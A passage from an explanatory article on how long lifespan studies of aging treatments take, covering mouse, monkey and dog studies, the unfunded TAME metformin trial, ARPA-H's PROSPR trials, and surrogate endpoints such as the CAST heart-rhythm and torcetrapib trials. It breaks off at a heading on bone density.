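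If the researchers had stopped when half the mice were dead, they would have concluded that the three repairs worked nearly as well without rapamycin. De Grey thinks the repairs worked but wore off after about a year, because the mice received them only at the start. A short human trial could also end too early to show that a treatment's benefit fades.

The interim figures were also too optimistic because the treated mice's advantage shrank as the study went on. In May 2024, the LEV Foundation (2024) compared how long treated and untreated mice had taken, from the start of treatment, to fall to the same level of survival. Treated females had taken 1.66 times as long and treated males 1.50 times, against a target of 2. But the oldest treated mice did not outlive the oldest controls by anything close to those ratios.

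For most of the study, males given all four treatments together did better than males given rapamycin alone, which supports de Grey's case for combinations. But the last three males on rapamycin alone outlived every male given all four. Males given only the senolytic or only the gene therapy did worse than untreated males.

Some of these differences are probably chance. The researchers planned to kill 12 mice in each group of 50 to examine their tissues, which leaves 38 to die naturally. A comparison of two groups would therefore include 76 natural deaths, enough by Schoenfeld's formula for a good chance of detecting a hazard ratio of about 0.48 or lower. Because the death rate of mice doubles roughly every three or four months, a hazard ratio of 0.48 corresponds to a lifespan gain of three or four months. A gain of 12 months would need a hazard ratio near 0.1. The study was easily large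 enough to detect the success de Grey hoped for, but too small to rank treatments that add a month or two. He has said he would prefer 500 mice per group.

RMR1 also had problems with how the mice received the treatments. The injectable senolytic inflamed the lining of the abdomen in pilot tests, so the researchers gave it by mouth instead. In its article on the results, the LEV Foundation says the drug probably broke down in the gut. The original plan was to give the gene therapy monthly, as in an earlier successful experiment, but the foundation's later accounts describe a single round of treatment. The study may therefore have barely tested two of its four treatments in the form that had looked promising.

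Correcting these faults requires new mice and another two years. The second study, RMR2, will use 2,000 mice, eight treatments in 20 combinations, and repeated doses. LEV Foundation researchers plan to give rapamycin to every mouse outside the true control groups, to test whether the other treatments improve on rapamycin alone. The new treatments include partial reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that return old cells to a younger state.

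Lack of money has been the main cause of RMR2's delay so far. The study's outline was largely complete in November 2023, and the LEV Foundation hoped to begin in the second half of 2025. By December 2025, the foundation's *Progress at LEVF* (2025) put the start of the main phase around the middle of 2026 and significant results in 2028. According to a later fundraising page, the study is only entering its pilot phase. The main study needs about $5 million, and the page lists $630,000 in donations. Tissue from the first study also remains frozen for lack of the $50,000 to $100,000 that the first analyses would cost.

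At $5 million for 2,000 mice, each mouse costs about $2,500. Fifty candidate drugs make 1,225 possible pairs, and testing every pair at once, with 50 mice of each sex, would take 122,500 mice and about $300 million. The experiment would still last two years, and groups of 50 would be too small to detect the smaller gains in lifespan. But it could replace a search that tests one pair after another and might go on for decades.

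An AI that predicted the best combinations would make most of those mice unnecessary. On its fundraising page, the LEV Foundation doubts that AI can do this yet, because AI learns from earlier experiments. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, depended on structures that researchers had collected over five decades. The foundation has an interest in this argument because it raises money for mouse experiments, but the argument is reasonable. Very few groups have measured how aging treatments interact over a whole lifespan, so a model would have little data to learn from.

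### Two monkey studies that disagreed

Calorie restriction has lengthened the lives of laboratory rodents since the 1930s. To test whether it works in a primate, two American groups studied rhesus monkeys, which typically live about 26 years in captivity and occasionally reach 40. The National Institute on Aging (NIA) began its study in 1987 and eventually included about 120 monkeys, some a year old and others over 20. The University of Wisconsin began in 1989 and eventually enrolled 76 monkeys, all adults aged 7 to 14. Both groups aimed to feed the restricted monkeys about 30% less.

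Twenty years later, Ricki Colman and colleagues at Wisconsin reported in *Science* that restriction worked. Of 38 restricted monkeys, 5 had died of age-related causes, against 14 of 38 controls. Deaths from all causes numbered 14 and 21, a difference that could easily be chance. The first count excluded deaths from causes such as injuries and complications of anaesthesia. Excluding them would be fair if they were unrelated to diet, but hungry, lean monkeys might be more likely to die under an anaesthetic, and the exclusion would then hide a harm. The doubt lasted until 2014, when the group reported that controls were dying from all causes at 1.8 times the rate of restricted monkeys.

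In the meantime, Julie Mattison and colleagues at the NIA had reported in *Nature* in 2012 that calorie restriction did not improve survival, whether the monkeys started young or old, although some measures of health were better. After a quarter of a century, two expensive studies of the same question in the same species had produced conflicting results.

The two groups then pooled their data, and in 2017 they published a joint analysis in *Nature Communications*. It traced the conflict to three differences in design:

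- **Diet.** The Wisconsin food came from purified ingredients, and more than a quarter of it was sugar. The NIA's food came from natural ingredients and contained about 4% sugar.
- **Control feeding.** Wisconsin's controls could eat as much as they wanted during the day. The NIA gave its controls measured portions to keep them from becoming obese, so they were lighter and, in effect, already mildly restricted.
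- **Age at onset.** Wisconsin enrolled only adults. Many of the NIA's monkeys began as juveniles, and starting that early brought them no gain in survival.

On this account, the Wisconsin study compared a reduced diet with overeating sugary food, while the NIA study compared a reduced diet with a sensible one. Both results could then be right, and restriction would help mainly by preventing the damage from overeating. The researchers took a more favourable view of restriction. They concluded that its benefits carry over to monkeys, and that the kind of food and the age at which restriction starts affect those benefits.

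The explanation is persuasive, but two studies can't prove it. They differed in all three respects, and in the ancestry of the monkeys, so nobody can calculate how much each difference contributed. To separate the effects of the three, researchers would have to test all eight combinations, each with a restricted group and a control group, which would take about 600 monkeys at Wisconsin's group size. The experiments could run at the same time, but if they began in 2017 and ran as long as Wisconsin's, they wouldn't produce results until between 2037 and 2042.

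The researchers also could not have corrected the old studies partway through. Many of the NIA's monkeys had died by 2012, and switching the survivors to the Wisconsin diet then would not have undone their two decades on the first diet. Repeating a lifespan study to fix an error takes another animal lifetime, far longer than rerunning a corrected computer program.

More monkeys would have shortened the first wait. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference that the Wisconsin study eventually found, a study needs about 126 deaths. Wisconsin had only 76 monkeys, so it was somewhat lucky to detect anything. A study with 760 monkeys would have reached 126 deaths when only a sixth of them had died, probably many years sooner. But keeping hundreds of monkeys for decades is extremely expensive, and many people would object on ethical grounds.

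The two protocols already contained the differences that the 2017 analysis identified, so a good enough scientist or AI comparing them in 1989 might have asked for a common diet and a third group with measured portions. This could have saved the second 25 years, but not the first.

### A pill for old dogs

Loyal, a company in San Francisco, is taking a different approach with LOY-002, a daily pill for dogs that are at least 10 years old and weigh at least 14 pounds (about 6 kilograms). The pill is meant to correct changes in metabolism that come with age, such as raised insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may allow Loyal to sell it before anyone knows whether it lengthens a dog's life.

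Congress created this route, called conditional approval, in 2004 for rare animal diseases and less common species. In 2018 it extended the route to other drugs that meet a serious or unmet need and whose effectiveness would be particularly difficult to prove. The FDA's *Eligibility Criteria for Expanded Conditional Approval of New Animal Drugs* (2021) include the need to follow each animal for a year or more among these difficulties, but exclude owners' reluctance to enrol their pets.

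The company must meet the usual standards for safety and manufacturing. For effectiveness, it only needs to show a "reasonable expectation" that the drug works. According to the FDA's *Conditional Approval Explained*, conditional approval lasts one year, and the agency can renew it four times if the company is making progress towards full proof. The company has four and a half years to submit that proof, and the FDA then has six months to review it. If the FDA hasn't granted full approval after five years, the company must stop selling the drug.

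The FDA accepted the evidence of expected effectiveness in February 2025 (Loyal, 2025) and the safety evidence by January 2026 (Loyal, 2026). Only the manufacturing section remained, and Loyal expected to complete it and apply for conditional approval in 2027. Veterinary Practice News' *$100M raised to advance canine longevity drug toward FDA review* gives a somewhat earlier target of late 2026 for submitting that section. In February 2025, Loyal had expected to finish both safety and manufacturing by the end of that year, so the schedule has slipped by a year or more for reasons unrelated to how long dogs live. Veterinarians still can't prescribe the pill, and ConsumerAffairs' *A pill to help dogs live longer moves closer to FDA approval* lists manufacturing as unfinished.

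Proof that LOY-002 lengthens dogs' lives has to come from the STAY trial, which compares it with a placebo in 1,300 dogs. The first dog received a dose in December 2023. Ellen Ratcliff, who runs the trial for Loyal, announced in July 2025 that it was full (*The STAY study finishes enrollment*, 2025). She writes that nearly three-quarters of its 72 clinics had never taken part in a clinical trial. Each dog can take part for up to four years, so the last ones would finish in mid-2029. If all the dogs had joined on the first day, the trial could have ended in December 2027, so recruitment adds about 19 months.

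Celine Halioua, Loyal's founder and chief executive, also estimates in *What is FDA conditional approval?* that the result will come in 2029. She acknowledges that Loyal will have no randomised evidence of longer life when sales begin, and writes that the drug will come off the market if STAY fails. If the FDA grants conditional approval in 2027, owners could buy the pill about two years before the result, but the result would come no sooner. A dog that starts the pill at 12 in 2027 would be 14 when its owner learns whether it works, and might die before then.

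This may still be worthwhile for the dogs if the drug is safe, because they have few years left and an effective drug in 2029 would come too late for most of them. *One step closer to a dog longevity drug*, by the veterinarian Brennen McKenzie on Loyal's website, reports that the company tested up to five times the intended dose and saw no clinically significant harm. Loyal's evidence also covers more than 400 pet dogs, some of which had taken the drug for up to a year. Owners would give the pill for several years, so the FDA has accepted it without knowing about harms that take longer to develop.

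STAY partly covers this gap because its dogs started before the customers' dogs. By the middle of 2027, the earliest participants will have been in the trial for three and a half years. A common harm that takes three years to appear should show up among them before any customer's dog has been on the drug that long. In this respect, selling a drug when a large trial is well under way is much safer than selling it before the trial starts.

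Early sales could also damage the trial. Owners in STAY don't know whether their dog is getting the drug or the placebo, and once veterinarians can prescribe LOY-002, some may leave the trial to be sure their dog gets the drug. If many did, a difference between the groups would be harder to detect, and Loyal might fail to prove the benefit of a drug that works. A second four-year trial starting in 2029 would miss the deadline.

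### How well results carry over to people

The waits in these studies do not simply follow the lifespans of the animals.

| Study | Animals | Age at first treatment | Began | Lifespan result | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Mouse Rejuvenation, first study | 1,000 mice | 19 months | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |
| STAY | 1,300 dogs | 10 years or older | 2023 | Expected 2029 | About 5.5 years |
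| Wisconsin | 76 monkeys | 7 to 14 years | 1989 | 2009 for age-related deaths, 2014 for all deaths | 20 to 25 years |
| NIA | About 120 monkeys | 1 to 23 years | 1987 | 2012 | 25 years |

Monkeys live roughly twice as long as dogs, but the monkey studies took about four times as long as STAY should. They had far fewer animals, and many of the monkeys were young or middle-aged when the studies began. A trial of 10,000 people aged around 70 could detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 in less than five years, sooner than either monkey study produced a result. Delaying a human trial until a new treatment had lengthened monkeys' lives would therefore make little sense.

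That leaves mice as the main way to screen treatments, and their results don't always carry over even to other mice. In the Interventions Testing Program, acarbose alone raised males' median lifespan by 22% and females' by only 5%. In 2010 Chen-Yu Liao and colleagues reported in *Aging Cell* that calorie restriction, tested in about 40 strains of mice, shortened life in more strains than it lengthened it. They had few animals per strain, so some of the individual results must be due to chance, but the overall variation is hard to dismiss.

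Mice also die of different things than people do. According to the LEV Foundation's design for RMR1, the two leading causes of death in the strain of mice it uses are cancer and the decline of the immune system, and researchers believe that rapamycin delays cancer. A drug that only delayed cancer could lengthen these mice's lives considerably, but it would do much less for people. Olshansky and colleagues calculated in 1990 that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in the United States, because people saved from cancer would soon die of something else.

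Even if a drug extends life in both mice and people, the size of the human benefit is uncertain. Rapamycin extended the lives of old female mice by 13%, or four months. In a person who would otherwise live to 80, the same proportional gain would be about ten years, while the same absolute gain would be four months. De Grey himself argued in *Gerontology* in 2005 that calorie restriction would add only two or three years in people. He reasoned that the response evolved to carry animals through famines, which last about as long for a person as for a mouse. Postponing old age by a season or two therefore adds a much smaller fraction to a human life than to a mouse's.

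This argument applies to rapamycin too, if the drug works by imitating the response to hunger. It doesn't apply to repairing damage, which is one reason de Grey prefers repair. But the best results in mice so far have come from drugs that alter metabolism. Rapamycin combined with trametinib, a cancer drug, raised median lifespan by 35% in females and 27% in males. Linda Partridge, one of the researchers, told the Lifespan Research Institute that she did not expect a similar extension in people but hoped for more years in good health.

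The LEV Foundation expects several repairs together to achieve more than one in people as well as in mice. It doesn't assume that its particular treatments will work in people, since different kinds of damage may limit life in different species. The expectation is a reasonable hope, but doctors would still need to know which drugs to give and at what dose. Nobody knows how often a longer life in mice predicts a longer life in people, because no drug that lengthens the lives of mice has yet gone through a trial designed to measure human lifespan.

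## TAME: a trial of aging in people that never began

The best-known plan for testing an aging drug in people is Targeting Aging with Metformin, or TAME. Metformin is a cheap pill that doctors have prescribed for type 2 diabetes for decades. Nir Barzilai, who directs aging research at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, wanted to give metformin or a placebo to people without diabetes and see whether those on the drug stayed free of disease for longer. The plan was to follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, according to Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*.

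Barzilai and his colleagues discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015. Leslie reported in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (March 2026) that the trial had never started because it lacked money. TAME therefore has no results.

### Counting several diseases as one outcome

Barzilai's group debated the trial's endpoint at a meeting in Spain, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, an article from the SENS Research Foundation, where de Grey was the founding chief science officer. A trial that counted only deaths would have taken too long in healthy volunteers. Volunteers who were already ill would have died sooner, but probably most often of heart disease, and critics could then have said that metformin had only treated heart disease.

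The group chose a composite endpoint, which counts several kinds of event as one outcome. The investigators would measure the time until a participant died or developed any disease on a list that covered cardiovascular disease, cancer and dementia, ignoring those the person already had. Stephen Kritchevsky, one of TAME's designers, described this endpoint at a public meeting on aging drugs in May 2026. The transcript is in *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which Congress created to support the FDA's work.

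A trial that counts more kinds of event collects the number of events it needs sooner. Suppose that 2% of untreated participants would die in the first year, that 6% would either die or develop one of the diseases, and that both rates then rise with age as Gompertz's law predicts. (These are round numbers for illustration, not TAME's planning assumptions.) If metformin cut both rates by a fifth, the trial would need 844 events. With 3,000 participants, it would take about 11 years to record 844 deaths, but about five to record 844 first events, whether death or disease.

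The saving disappears if the drug affects only part of the pool. Suppose metformin prevented a fifth of cardiovascular disease and nothing else, and cardiovascular disease made up a third of the events. The pooled rate would fall by only 7%, and the trial would need about 8,800 events, nearly three times its number of participants. Counting cardiovascular disease alone would take about 11 years, which is slow but possible. With three equally common outcomes, pooling shortens a trial only if the drug's average effect across all three is more than about 58% of its effect on the one it prevents best.

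Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) raised this worry, Kritchevsky said. They asked whether metformin would affect every component equally and whether the most common one would drive the result. One wanted a separate trial for each disease, which would have defeated the purpose. Reviewers also objected that a positive result wouldn't show that metformin worked by slowing aging. This is a fair point, since blood-pressure pills can prevent strokes, heart attacks and deaths, yet few people would call them aging drugs. TAME's designers had a partial answer. Many participants would already be taking pills for blood pressure or cholesterol, so any further benefit from metformin would probably come from some other effect.

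A trial of a drug for older people may already have failed because its endpoint was too broad. At the May meeting, Joan Mannick of the biotechnology company Altos Labs described her work on trials of mTOR inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes rapamycin. Low doses reduced respiratory infections in phase 2, where a laboratory test had to confirm each infection. For phase 3, the FDA asked her team to count anyone with the symptoms, whether or not a test found an infection, and the trial failed. Mannick blames the endpoint. She may be right, because older people often have such symptoms without being infected, and illnesses that the drug can't prevent would dilute its effect, but the trial would also have failed if the drug didn't work.

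Kritchevsky is now planning HALO, a five-year trial of calorie restriction in older adults. Its endpoint is an index of about 14 health problems. His team chose these problems partly because there was evidence that losing weight reduces them. This should keep problems that don't respond to weight loss from diluting the measured effect, but it makes the trial weaker evidence about aging in general.

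David Allison, of Baylor College of Medicine, would rather count deaths. He told the meeting that anyone who dislikes a composite can build another from the same data and get a different answer, whereas everyone agrees on what a death is. He proposes comparing death rates over about five years in people of many different ages. His group reanalyzed complete lifespan studies in rats and mice, ignoring everything after two years. They nearly always reached the same conclusion as with the full data, although this method needed about five times as many animals. The exceptions could still matter if a benefit fades late, as it did in the LEV Foundation's first mouse study.

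### Eleven years of fundraising

The health news site STAT dates the project to 2013, when Barzilai and two other researchers won a grant from the National Institute on Aging to plan a trial. By STAT's account, the FDA agreed to the design in 2015. But the agency's chief scientist, Steven Kozlowski, who attended a meeting about the trial, told the May 2026 audience that the investigators say they discussed the trial with the FDA, and that he didn't think the agency had said much about it publicly.

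Some FDA officials wanted the investigators to stop the trial early if metformin clearly prevented any one of the diseases, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. Stopping early would have brought a useful drug to some patients sooner, but left open whether metformin delayed the other diseases. Barzilai insisted on the composite endpoint and seems to have prevailed.

Barzilai then had to raise the money, an estimated $30 million to $75 million. The NIH offered about $9 million, mainly to look for biomarkers. Metformin is a generic drug, so no company stood to profit from paying for the rest. Barzilai told STAT that Adam Neumann, the founder of WeWork, had offered to cover the whole cost before his fortune collapsed. He also said that Hevolution, a Saudi-backed foundation, would pay a third, but a spokesperson said it had made no decision. In December 2022 Barzilai called the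 trial fully funded, and a few weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that he had $22 million. He told STAT that he had "no credibility anymore" after predicting every year that TAME was about to start.

If recruitment had begun in 2016 and taken two years, the last participant would have finished in 2024, so lack of money is the main reason nobody knows the answer today. Money also determined much of the trial's planned six-year length. On the same illustrative figures, a trial with 30,000 participants would have recorded enough events in about six months, plus the treatment lag, which biology requires. Nobody knows how long that lag would be, but it could be several years for cancer and dementia, which often develop long before a doctor diagnoses them.

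Regulation delayed TAME by about two years at most, the time between the planning grant and the FDA meeting. It probably slows patented drugs more. Eric Morgen, of the drug company BioAge Labs, told the May meeting that companies have to win approval for one disease after another, and that investors put little value on a prevention trial so long and so far in the future. Fight Aging! points out that any company with enough money could have used TAME's design. Companies have preferred to test their drugs against single diseases, which suggests that a friendly meeting with the FDA is not enough to attract investors.

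### Whether metformin was worth testing

Much of the case for metformin comes from studies of people who already take it. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* reports that patients starting metformin died at lower rates than patients on sulfonylureas, an older class of diabetes drug, and even than healthy people. The review warns that such comparisons can mislead, because patients on metformin may differ from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

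*Finding Ponce de Leon's Pill* reports that randomised trials found lower mortality in overweight people with diabetes who took metformin. But patients' risk of dying rose when they took it together with a sulfonylurea. In one experiment, metformin did not lengthen the lives of male rats, but neither did a restricted diet, which usually works in rodents.

The evidence is thinner in people without diabetes. *A Critical Review of the Evidence That Metformin Is a Putative Anti-Aging Drug* describes a trial in 14 older people with impaired glucose tolerance, a blood sugar problem milder than diabetes. Six weeks of metformin changed several biological pathways linked to aging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether anyone would stay healthy for longer. In a study of people with prediabetes, those who took metformin were no less likely to become frail over ten years than those given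 a placebo. Metformin also failed in the Interventions Testing Program, where rapamycin succeeded.

*A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* concludes that TAME would probably prevent a few cases of diabetes and do little else. The SENS Research Foundation favours repairing damage over drugs that alter metabolism, so it has a reason to be sceptical, but the negative results came from other groups, and they make metformin a poor candidate for a drug against aging. Fight Aging! thinks that rapamycin would have been a better choice, and that Barzilai picked metformin because its long safety record gave the FDA nothing to object to.

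De Grey was also doubtful, though he supported the trial. In 2019 he wrote that he couldn't call TAME the best use of $75 million against aging, but that it was "a genuinely good use". He valued it for the precedent, as did Barzilai, who told STAT that metformin was "a tool to get aging as an indication", meaning a condition for which a regulator approves a drug.

The precedent might have been weaker than the investigators hoped. If metformin had failed, the FDA would have had nothing to approve, and companies still wouldn't know whether the agency would approve a drug that succeeded. A failure would also have been hard to interpret, because a trial of 3,000 people could easily miss a small effect. Even so, the trial would have shown how often healthy people in their late sixties and seventies have these events and whether enough of them will take a placebo for six years, which anyone planning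 a trial of a better drug needs to know.

### Aging as an indication

The FDA still has no indication for aging and has not accepted any biomarker of aging as a surrogate endpoint, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of the May meeting. Inc. Russia reports that the European Medicines Agency doesn't recognise aging as an indication either.

The THRIVE Act is the most ambitious U.S. proposal to change this. The Kitalys Institute and a partner group announced the first draft in March 2025, in the Healthspan Action Coalition's *An important step towards slowing aging* (2025). According to the coalition's policy page, the two groups are developing the act "for introduction in the U.S. Congress". Kitalys has since prepared a 2026 version, which Inc. Russia says is not guaranteed to pass.

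Morgen told the May meeting that a drug would qualify by preventing or reversing at least two age-related diseases. A company could start selling it for healthspan, meaning years of good health, at about the time the FDA first approved it for a single disease. The company would then have five years to produce much stronger evidence and another five to produce proof, and would have to stop selling the drug if it missed either deadline.

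Sales would help pay for the long trials, and TAME lacked such funding. But people might take a drug for ten years before anyone knew whether it worked, while the conditional approval that Loyal is seeking for its dog pill allows five. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, warned that healthy people should tolerate less risk than patients do. The two-disease rule is also a loose test of aging, since a blood-pressure pill might pass it.

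A smaller proposal has a clearer route through Congress. The *MDTD Whitepaper* (2026) from A4LI, a group that lobbies for longevity research, proposes faster FDA handling of drugs aimed at several diseases, without lowering the standard of proof. It would add this provision to the bill that renews the fees drug companies pay the FDA. That bill is due to reach Congress by January 2027.

### PROSPR and its trials

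Public money for human trials arrived in February 2026. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that funds risky medical research, awarded up to $144 million to seven teams under a five-year program called PROSPR. The full amount is almost twice the highest estimate of TAME's cost. The funding isn't entirely secure, because the White House has asked Congress to cut ARPA-H's budget by $555 million in 2027. The National Law Review's *Aging, Reimagined* says Congress is unlikely to adopt the request as written.

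The largest trial, VITAL-H, will test three approved drugs in generally healthy people aged 60 to 65, according to UT Health San Antonio's *Barshop Institute to receive up to $38 million from ARPA-H* (2026). The drugs are rapamycin, semaglutide (a weight-loss drug) and dapagliflozin, an SGLT-2 inhibitor that treats diabetes by making the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. The investigators will test whether the drugs slow the decline of physical and mental function. The trial will have 726 participants and start enrolling in 2027, according to an unofficial website, *Trial at a Glance*.

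Another team will test censavudine, a drug first developed for HIV. As people age, virus-like stretches of their DNA called retrotransposons become more active, and the immune system can react to them as it would to an infection, causing inflammation. Censavudine blocks an enzyme that retrotransposons need to copy themselves. According to Brown University's *With federal award of up to $22 million, researchers to study treatment* (2026), the team will first treat mice long-term, then give at least 200 healthy people aged 60 to 65 the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks.

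Neither trial could measure survival. About 1% of people in their early sixties die each year, so a group of 726 would have only about seven deaths a year.

### Intrinsic capacity as an endpoint

The censavudine team will instead measure intrinsic capacity, a World Health Organization measure of function covering mobility, cognition, vitality, senses and psychological health. In April 2026 ARPA-H brought together experts, including sceptics, to agree on how trials should measure it. They proposed this first set of tests:

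| Area | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| Mobility | Walking speed and a short test of physical performance |
| Cognition | A general screening test, plus one of processing speed or planning |
| Psychological health | Questionnaires on depression and on anxiety or distress |
| Senses | Eyesight and hearing |
| Vitality | No fixed test yet; candidates include grip strength, breathing and fatigue |

Kelly Anderson of ARPA-H presented the recommendations on 27 May 2026 at the Reagan-Udall Foundation's meeting, which FDA officials attended. The meeting was for discussion, not a formal submission to the agency. The experts advised researchers to report each area separately and, for now, to use most of the results as secondary outcomes. Mobility or cognition could be the main endpoint if there was good reason to expect the drug to affect it during the trial. The experts did not recommend one overall score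 as a main endpoint for every trial or consider intrinsic capacity a proven surrogate. A Stanford-led team has up to $34.5 million to develop an overall score anyway, and has begun the FDA's process for qualifying such measures.

A score needs far fewer participants than a count of deaths, because everyone contributes a result, including those who stay well. For two equal groups, the total number needed is

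n = 4(z₁ + z₂)²(1 − ρ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference the drug makes, in standard deviations of the score, and ρ is the correlation between a person's scores before and after treatment. The z terms are the same as in the formula for deaths. With a correlation of 0.7, a trial of 200 people has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

A 48-week trial is unlikely to detect slower aging. If the average score falls by one standard deviation between the ages of 60 and 80, even a drug that stopped the decline completely would make a difference of less than a twentieth of a standard deviation in 48 weeks, about a seventh of what the trial can reliably detect. To show an effect, censavudine would have to improve people's function substantially, not just slow its decline. XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition, explicitly requires such an improvement.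 Its finalists have a year or less to improve muscle, cognitive and immune function by the equivalent of at least ten years.

If a drug only slows decline, lengthening the trial helps more than enrolling more people, because the difference between the groups keeps growing. On the same assumptions, detecting a complete halt in decline would take about 8,600 people in a one-year trial, 950 in a three-year trial and 340 in a five-year trial. As with a trial that counts deaths, a sponsor with enough money could still get a result in one year, but the cost rises steeply as the trial gets shorter.

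An improvement in walking or memory is a benefit in itself, so the FDA could approve a drug for it without proof that anyone lives longer. Justin Penzenstadler, an FDA official, told the May meeting that measures of how people feel and function need much less validation than biomarkers do. But anyone who uses an intrinsic capacity score to claim that a drug lengthens life is treating the score as a surrogate endpoint for survival. In several large studies, people with higher intrinsic capacity were less likely to die in the following years, even after researchers accounted for age and existing diseases, but this doesn't show that raising the score lengthens life. Cataract surgery, for example, would raise a person's eyesight score without slowing the aging of the heart.

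## Heart-rhythm drugs and bone density: a surrogate that misled and one that held

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they often prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The extra beats predicted survival, as intrinsic capacity does, but when researchers counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Bone density has proved a much better guide to fractures, but the evidence for this came from some fifty trials.

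### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The extra beats start in the heart's lower chambers, before the next regular beat is due. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes them as a risk factor for death after a heart attack. Many heart attack survivors die suddenly when the same chambers fall into a chaotic rhythm. Doctors reasoned that an extra beat could set off that rhythm, so reducing the number of extra beats should prevent deaths.

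In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study to test whether four drugs could safely reduce extra heartbeats over a year. Each of the 500 patients received one of the drugs or a placebo. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the pilot was too small to show any effect on deaths.

The full trial, CAST, was designed to count deaths. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this stage, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. This design favored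 the theory, because the comparison included only people whose extra beats a drug had suppressed.

The investigators stopped testing encainide and flecainide in 1989. Echt and colleagues' final count covers 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
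| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In total, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, against 3.5% of those on placebo. The drugs increased deaths from abnormal rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent, and Echt and colleagues could not explain how. Non-fatal problems, including new heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning of the extra deaths.

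The trial continued as CAST-II with moricizine, the third drug. The investigators stopped it early too, after 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest within two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial needs about 55 deaths to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in CAST, which recorded 89 deaths. A trial three times the size of the 1982 pilot and about as long would probably have exposed the harm years earlier. The surrogate made this research cheaper but saved hardly any time, because the patients were ill enough for deaths to accumulate quickly.

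### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, was meant to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer tested the drug in 15,067 high-risk patients, all of whom also took a statin. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%.

In December 2006 Pfizer stopped the trial because 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on the statin alone. A month earlier, the board monitoring the trial had seen no reason to stop it, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). In the final analysis, the hazard ratio for death was 1.58. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but the deaths ended the trial after a median follow-up of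 only 550 days.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These effects may explain the deaths, though nobody has proved it. The fall in LDL is more worrying, because LDL is one of the better surrogates in medicine, and statins that lower it by a similar amount prevent heart attacks. A marker that had worked well for one class of drugs failed to identify a harmful drug in another class.

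Raising HDL may not help. Dalcetrapib, a related drug that raised HDL but hardly changed LDL, brought no benefit in a trial of 15,871 patients. Anacetrapib, another related drug, modestly reduced heart attacks and similar events in a 2017 trial, by about as much as its effect on LDL would predict.

### How a marker can predict death and still fail

A marker can predict death without causing it. Damaged heart muscle produces extra beats and also makes death more likely, so the beats would predict death even if suppressing them didn't help the patient. HDL may be a similar case.

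A drug may also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the marker, even when the marker lies on the causal path, as torcetrapib may have done through blood pressure. Something similar must have happened in CAST, because if the extra beats had been only a harmless sign of damage, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged. In their 1996 paper *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets also describe diseases that reach the outcome by several paths, only one of which runs through the marker. A drug that acts on that path alone could improve the marker a great deal and the outcome only slightly.

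Sometimes a marker doesn't measure what researchers think it does. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (Cummings and Kritchevsky, 2022) gives the example of MK-0773, a drug for muscle loss in old age. It increased patients' lean mass but not their leg strength or walking speed, perhaps because lean mass is a poor measure of muscle.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a marker should count as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment changes the marker is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. In practice, this mainly requires that the marker help predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. If two patients have the same marker value, knowing which of them took the drug should not improve a doctor's prediction of who will die.

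Extra heartbeats met the first condition but not the second. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients taking the drugs died more often, so the drugs must have had a harmful effect that did not show up in the number of extra beats.

The second condition is hard to verify, as Molenberghs (2002) notes of Prentice's criteria in general. No trial can prove that a drug's leftover effect is exactly zero, and a small trial will often miss a real one. Statisticians therefore also estimate what share of a treatment's effect the marker explains. But a high share in one trial applies to one drug and could be partly luck.

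The later approach compares many trials. For each one, researchers calculate how much the drug changed the marker and the outcome compared with the control group. They plot each trial as a point and fit a line. If the marker is a good surrogate, the drugs that improve it most will also improve the outcome most. The usual measure of fit is r², the fraction of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for.

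Researchers can use the same plot to calculate a threshold for future trials, which is the smallest improvement in the marker for which the line predicts a benefit even after a generous allowance for error.

### Bone density and fractures

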